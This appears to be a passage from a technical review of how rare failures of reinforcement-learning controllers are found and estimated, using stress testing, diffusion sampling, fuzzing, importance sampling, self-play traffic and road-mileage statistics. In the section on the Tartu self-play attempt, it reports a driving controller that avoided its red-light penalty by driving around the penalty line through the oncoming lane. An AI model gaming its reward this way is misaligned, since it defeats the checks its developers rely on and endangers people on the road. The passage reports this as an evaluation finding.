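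Xu, Wang and colleagues therefore counted only new failures. Their predictor is a world model, a network that simulates the episode step by step and estimates whether it ends in failure. On the driving task, an average of 12.2 of its 50 proposed scenarios produced new failures, compared with 6.8 for the best competing method. On the humanoid task, the figures were 21.5 and 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. In both tasks, the world model got its best results when they drew a large pool of scenarios and ran those it ranked most likely to fail, much as Uesato and colleagues had done.

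### Disturbing a truck's perception

Uesato and colleagues choose only how an episode starts. A tester can also interfere while the episode runs, for example by adding errors to the sensor readings, but choosing those errors over hundreds of time steps is a control problem. Adaptive stress testing solves this problem with reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely paths to a near mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

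Warner and colleagues used this method on the commercial truck planner that had no collisions in 2,000 naive episodes. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, but the planner does not. At each time step, the adversary adds an error to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Its reward is the logarithm of that error's probability under the noise model, so the rewards over an episode sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence of errors. If there is no collision, the adversary receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. It therefore does best by causing a collision with errors that are as probable as possible.

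The same team also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, a method from Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps, as many image generators do. In this case the samples are sequences of sensor errors:

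1. Draw sequences from the base distribution, simulate them and record how close each came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that the most dangerous share of them meets, 30% in the truck study.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences with a requested level of danger.
4. Request levels between the threshold and outright failure, simulate the results and tighten the threshold.
5. Retrain on the dangerous sequences collected so far, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

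This approach resembles the cross-entropy method but uses a flexible network instead of a fitted Gaussian. It aims to reproduce the full range of failures in proportion to their probability, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure.

Delecki and colleagues compared stress testing with diffusion sampling on a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Stress testing made the lander miss in 91% of runs, but those failures resembled only 3% of a reference set of 1,000 failures from naive runs. Diffusion sampling made it miss in 67% of runs, and those failures resembled 88% of the set. Collecting the reference set took 2 billion naive runs, so the same comparison would not be feasible on a slow commercial simulator.

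On the truck, each method trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran 300 more. Stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of the 300, but the disturbances it used were similar to one another and improbable. Their average log-probability was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the collisions from diffusion sampling. A leftward error in the estimate made the truck collide, but the adversary also pushed the estimate to the right beforehand, which did not contribute to the collision. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had already reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method keeps finding the same types of failure, often unavoidable ones, and had changed the reward to counter this.

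Diffusion sampling found nine collisions in 300 episodes. Warner and colleagues describe them as more likely and more diverse, although nine is a small sample for judging diversity. Four were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. The other five were planner failures. These results do not give a crash rate for the truck, because the noise model represents the largest errors the sensor specification allows rather than those of a real sensor, and the researchers did not convert the collisions into an estimate of p.

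### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

Fuzz testing, a technique from software engineering, generates many inputs, often by mutating earlier ones, and records which make the program crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three controllers: one that rocks a car out of a valley, one that walks on two legs, and one that drives in the city simulator CARLA. Each method had 12 hours per task.

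MDPFuzz, a fast, simple fuzzer, found the most crashes on every task. For the walker it found 11,945, compared with 8,026 for random testing and 97 for SeqDivFuzz, which spends much of its time checking whether each episode differs from earlier ones. But in CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. Different fuzzers also found crashes from almost entirely different starting scenarios, which is a reason to use more than one.

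Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, since it spends no time choosing scenarios and can run more of them, but it came fourth in CARLA. Its good results depend on failures being fairly common. The three controllers fail in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests. If the walker had failed once in 100,000 episodes, the 445,000 random episodes in its test would have produced about four crashes. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about failures that rare.

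A crash is evidence of a fault only if some controller could have avoided it. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more robust controller completed the same scenario. This check is conservative because it also discards avoidable crashes when the second controller fails too. In CARLA, the second controller fails in 2.5% of random tests.

Many fuzzers use low reward as a sign that failure is near, but a strong controller can earn full reward even when it nearly fails. In a pole-balancing task, for example, every successful episode earns 500 points, even if the pole almost fell. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) proposes Prior Random Testing, which does not use reward. The tester first specifies which scenarios should be hardest, such as those where the pole starts with the largest tilt and speed. The method favours those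 scenarios and spreads the remaining tests evenly.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on four controllers that fail in 0.056% to 0.226% of random tests. In the pole task, it found a first failure after 63 episodes on average, against 492 for random testing and 2,341 for MDPFuzz. On a humanoid it took 525 episodes against 1,261. MDPFuzz was quicker on the valley car (96 episodes against 444), where reward is a useful guide to failures and the tester's guess about the hardest region was slightly off. In the three simpler tasks, failures clustered in the expected regions, but there were also isolated ones elsewhere. Only the evenly spread tests find the isolated failures, and they do so inefficiently.

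### Retraining on the failures found

Developers can train the controller on the failures they find, but it may get worse elsewhere. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the walking controller on the crashes from each fuzzer, mixed with ordinary experience, and then ran the fuzzers again. When the same fuzzer was used for retraining and testing, the largest improvement was with QDFuzz, which looks for crashes that differ in behaviour. It found 41.5% fewer crashes after retraining.

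MDPFuzz, however, found 31% more crashes in that retrained controller than in the original. On 1,000 random scenarios, the failure rate went from 1.6% to 1.9%, a difference of three scenarios that could easily be chance. But about 15 of the 19 failures were in scenarios the original controller had passed, so retraining had replaced most of the old failures with new ones. SeqDivFuzz had supplied the fewest crashes for retraining, but retraining on them reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods, by between 2% and 80%.

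Results from driving are similarly mixed. *DRARL* (2025) tested a controller trained directly on logs of disengagements, when the automated system hands over or loses control of the car. The controller passed only slightly more than half of the test cases resembling those logs. Training from the moment of disengagement hardly helped, because the mistake usually came earlier. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports a better outcome from gradually introducing generated adversarial scenarios during training. In ordinary recorded traffic, the resulting controller completed 77% of its routes, against 67% for one trained with another adversarial method. Their collision rates, 16% and 18%, were too close to show which controller collides less often.

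## Why a low estimated risk can be wrong

If a search overlooks one of the ways a controller fails, importance sampling may leave it out of the risk estimate. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that if the sample includes no failures of that kind, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise. Uesato and colleagues argued that a neglected kind of failure would make their estimates vary widely, but that happens only if the sample includes at least one such failure.

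### A missed failure mode

Suppose x is the strength of a crosswind, positive from the left and negative from the right, with a standard normal distribution. The car leaves the road if x is above 4 or below −3.6:

P(x > 4) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵
P(x < −3.6) ≈ 15.9 × 10⁻⁵
p ≈ 19.1 × 10⁻⁵

A tester who knows only about the wind from the left centres her proposal distribution on 4. Half of her episodes end in failure. After 100,000 episodes, she reports a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 0.7%, but the true probability is six times higher.

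Her estimator is still unbiased, but its average over all possible tests equals p only because a very small fraction of those tests give enormous estimates. The importance weight here is e^(8−4x), which is about 0.0003 at x = 4 and about 5 billion at x = −3.6. Her proposal distribution produces a wind below −3.6 about once in 70 trillion episodes. If one appeared among her 100,000 episodes, the estimate would exceed 50,000, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Any test she is likely to run will contain no such wind, so it will give an estimate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard error that is also too small.

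Naive Monte Carlo would have given a better estimate. In 100,000 episodes, it would have produced about 19 failures, 16 of them from the right, for a relative error of 23%.

The theorem covers any controller that fails above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, when the proposal distribution is centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the relative error computed from the sample very probably grows only polynomially. If k is well above 1, the missed failures are much rarer than the ones found, so leaving them out hardly changes the estimate. In the crosswind example k is 0.9, so most of the risk lies on the side she missed.

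Arief and colleagues saw the same effect in a two-dimensional test with two separate failure regions. A cross-entropy search with a single Gaussian found one region and gave an estimate about 50% too low, usually with a reported error under 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy search with two Gaussians did well, but a tester would have to know that she needed two. A longer version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), warns that standard diagnostic checks can miss the error too. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, which it calls "under-coverage", in estimating how often a language model produces a rare output.

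### Bounds that allow for missed failures

Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep-PrAE, reports an upper bound on p instead of an estimate:

1. Collect scenarios with any search method and label each one safe or failing.
2. Count a scenario as safe only if it is no more extreme than some safe scenario already tested. Count everything else as a possible failure.
3. Train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then shift its threshold until the region it classes as safe lies entirely inside the safe region from step 2.
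4. Use importance sampling to estimate the probability of everything outside that boundary, with a Gaussian centred on the most probable point of each part.

The last step uses the network instead of the simulator, so it needs no further episodes. The bound remains valid even if the network is poor, but it is looser.

Step 2 assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario causes a failure, every scenario at least as extreme in all its variables also causes one. Under this assumption, a car that copes when the vehicle ahead brakes hard for three seconds must also cope when that vehicle brakes gently for two.

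In the driving test, a car followed a human-driven vehicle for 60 seconds while 15 random inputs set the leader's acceleration. Naive Monte Carlo found no crashes in 10,000 episodes. Arief and colleagues summarise the tightness of their bounds as 10⁻², compared with 10⁻⁶ for a simpler version without the neural network. These figures are probably the ratio of the lower bound to the upper, though they don't spell this out. If so, the Deep-PrAE bounds are about a factor of 100 apart. They also say 1,000 runs would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, with a relative error of around 1%. That 1% is the sampling error of the bound, and the bound can differ from the true rate by much more.

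The following car used a fixed rule for keeping its distance, and even this system was only close to monotone. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning may be less so. Lin and colleagues found isolated failures far from the region where they expected trouble, which is hard to reconcile with the monotonicity assumption. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold without this assumption.

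Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do without monotonicity. They mix the base distribution into the proposal distribution, so that a share 1 − α of episodes comes from normal operation. No importance weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). After N episodes, the following bound holds with confidence 1 − β:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

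Here p̂ is the importance sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The guarantee requires independent episodes and exact formulas for both distributions.

Suppose the crosswind tester draws 10% of her 100,000 episodes from the base distribution. She can expect 1.6 failures in wind from the right, each with a weight of about 10, but one test in five would contain none and give an estimate near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The bound is safe but loose, because at 95% confidence its last term alone is 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times the true p.

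The last term also limits how small a probability the method can certify. Even with W close to 1 and no failures, this term is 8.6/N at 95% confidence, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of 3/N for a naive run with no failures. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁵ would take at least 860,000 episodes with this method, compared with 300,000 failure-free episodes in a naive run.

The method is more useful when failures are common enough to observe. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on two systems with failure probabilities near 1%, neither trained by reinforcement learning. For a simulated quadrotor, a million episodes gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from naive sampling. The true failure probability was about 0.0137. The learned failure region missed some failures, but the episodes from the base distribution kept the bound valid.

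### Errors in the base distribution

Every method so far takes the base distribution P as given. Suppose that in the simulator a child runs into the road once in 100,000 episodes, and that the controller hits the child 10% of the time and never fails otherwise. The estimate of p is then 10⁻⁶. If children actually run into the road once in 10,000 episodes, the true p is 10⁻⁵. The importance weight P(x)/Q(x) contains P as a factor, so a tenfold error in P causes a tenfold error in the estimate. Running more episodes narrows the error bar but does not correct the error from P.

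Measuring the true frequency means counting rare events again, and estimating a frequency of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million recorded episodes. A tester can still check how much the estimated risk depends on P by recomputing the weights of the episodes she has already run with a different P and seeing how much the estimate changes.

This check works only for scenarios that the simulator can produce. The behaviour of other drivers is especially hard to model because they react to the car under test. O'Kelly and colleagues, for instance, trained their traffic model on recordings from a single stretch of motorway, which contain little information about manoeuvres that nobody made there. Comparing simulated crash rates with accident records, as the Michigan researchers did, helps to catch large errors, but the total rates can match even when the rate for one rare kind of crash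 is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Controllers tested among copies of themselves

The choice of traffic matters a great deal for controllers trained by self-play, in which one controller drives every car and learns from all of them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a controller, trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. It drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In a long test afterwards, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, the paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers.

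In that test, all the other drivers were copies of the controller, and the researchers had set every copy to prioritize safety. They had also reduced the random noise in the cars' movements and let the controller act more often. The result is good evidence that the copies drive safely around one another, but the crash rate applies only if everyone drives like that.

The same controller was also tested on benchmarks with other kinds of traffic. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan and 187 in 44,097 on Waymax, both of which start from recorded real-world driving. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so on Waymax it averaged at least one collision every 24 km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all the collisions and blamed most of them on the benchmarks. In 41.7% of the Waymax cases, for example, the car was already touching something at the start. They judged only five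 collisions to be both avoidable and the controller's fault.

Five collisions still amount to at least one every 880 km, thousands of times the rate in the long test. Neither figure is a road crash rate, because benchmark scenarios are not a fair sample of ordinary driving and the developers decided which collisions counted. But the gap does show that a collision rate measured in one simulated world can poorly predict the rate in another.

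#### The attempt to reproduce Gigaflow

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes an attempt to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. On standard test routes in CARLA, the two Tartu controllers scored 30 and 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow's had scored 93. On Waymax, they collided in 4.3% and 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's. The Tartu networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, were trained on a different map and had far less driving experience, so their low scores don't refute the Gigaflow results.

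The failures are more informative than the scores. In the training simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and the car pays a penalty for crossing it. One controller sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed in CARLA. A test that used the training simulator's own definition would have counted none of them. (Most of the others came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation.)

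Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 encounters in which one car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. Copies of the controller drove both cars and never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies followed their own convention, which works as long as every driver shares it, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

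#### Collision rates in different traffic

A controller's collision rate on new roads can underestimate its risk if the test doesn't include drivers who behave differently from those it trained with. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports a collision rate of only 0.44% on 10,000 scenes that its controller had never seen, but the same controller drove all the cars.

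Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues measured both kinds of traffic in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026). They trained one controller by self-play alone and others by self-play with a penalty for straying from human driving, learned from recordings of different lengths.

| Human driving used in training | Collision rate among copies | Collision rate among replayed human drivers |
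|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The human data helped in both tests, but the test among copies became less informative as the controllers improved. The last controller's collision rate rounded to zero in that test but was still 1.4% in the other. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the controller trained without human data collided 7.6% of the time among rule-based cars and 8.7% among replayed humans.

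Replayed drivers are an imperfect stand-in for people, because they follow their recorded paths whatever the controller's car does. Some will hit it from behind when a real driver would have braked. When only collisions the controller caused are counted, the rate among replayed drivers falls from 2.7% to 2.1% without human data, and from 2.0% to 0.7% with 30 minutes of it. A controller can therefore look too safe when tested among copies of itself and too dangerous when tested among replayed drivers.

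Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, conclude that self-play controllers overfit to the traffic they trained with. On 1,000 demanding scenes, theirs scored 59 out of 100 in its own kind of traffic, 45 among rule-based cars and 37 among replayed humans. (These are not collision rates. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise the score reflects the quality of the driving.)

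The paper's results are also consistent with self-play traffic being easier to drive in, which could explain much of the self-play controller's drop in score. A rule-based planner that had not trained in any of this traffic scored 29, 24 and 21 in the same three settings. A simpler one scored 21, 15 and 12, a relative drop about as large as the self-play controller's. Under either explanation, a risk estimate from self-play traffic would be too low.

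All of these tests also give the controller the positions of nearby cars directly, with little or no sensor error. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that sensing must be modelled much more closely before their findings can be used in a working system. They also say that researchers must apply techniques for transferring controllers from simulation to reality before making claims about self-play controllers in the physical world.

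### What road mileage can settle

Driving on public roads removes the need to model other drivers, but it means going back to counting events, which is slow. A fleet has to record about 96 events to estimate their rate with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20%, the standard Kalra and Paddock used in their mileage calculation. The table applies this standard to crashes of different severity, and to a fleet that has driven 100 million miles. The death and injury rates are the American averages from Kalra and Paddock's report, and the crash rate is the one Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, converted to miles.

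| Event | Human rate | Expected in 100 million miles | Miles needed to measure that rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1 per 515,000 miles | 194 | 49 million |
| Injury | 1 per 1.3 million miles | 77 | 125 million |
| A more serious event, for illustration | 1 per 10 million miles | 10 | 960 million |
| Death | 1 per 92 million miles | 1.1 | 8.8 billion |

A fleet that crashes half as often as human drivers can show it over 100 million miles, since it would have about 97 police-reported crashes instead of 194. That distance is also enough to show a halved injury rate, but not a halved death rate. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 34% chance of recording no deaths over that distance, and one half as deadly would have a 58% chance, so a record of no deaths is less than twice as likely for the safer fleet.

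A controller's crash rate can be a poor guide to its death rate, because the ratio between minor and severe crashes can differ from one controller to another. In Cornelisse and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the self-play controller caused 213 collisions in 10,000 scenes, and the one with human data caused 62. About 50 of the self-play controller's collisions were severe, with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour at impact, compared with about one for the controller with human data. Another change to a controller could just as well reduce minor collisions and leave the severe ones.

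The comparison also depends on which human crash rate is used. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco, 33 times the national police-reported rate. A fleet that drives mainly in dense cities could look dangerous against the national rate even if it looks safe against the San Francisco rate.

Software updates make the evidence weaker still. If a fleet's 100 million miles are spread evenly over ten versions of the software, the current version has driven only 10 million. Even if those miles were free of serious crashes, the upper bound from the rule of three would be one serious crash per 3.3 million miles. Counting the earlier miles too means assuming that no update introduced a new kind of failure.

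That assumption can fail even if the overall failure rate hardly changes. When Kang and colleagues retrained their walking controller, it failed about as often as before, but mostly in scenarios that the old version had passed. If an update introduces a fault that causes one crash per 10 million miles, there is a 90% chance that the fault will cause no crashes in the updated fleet's first million miles. Developers can run the old and new versions through the same simulated scenarios before release. This should reveal many new faults, but only in situations that the simulator can produce.
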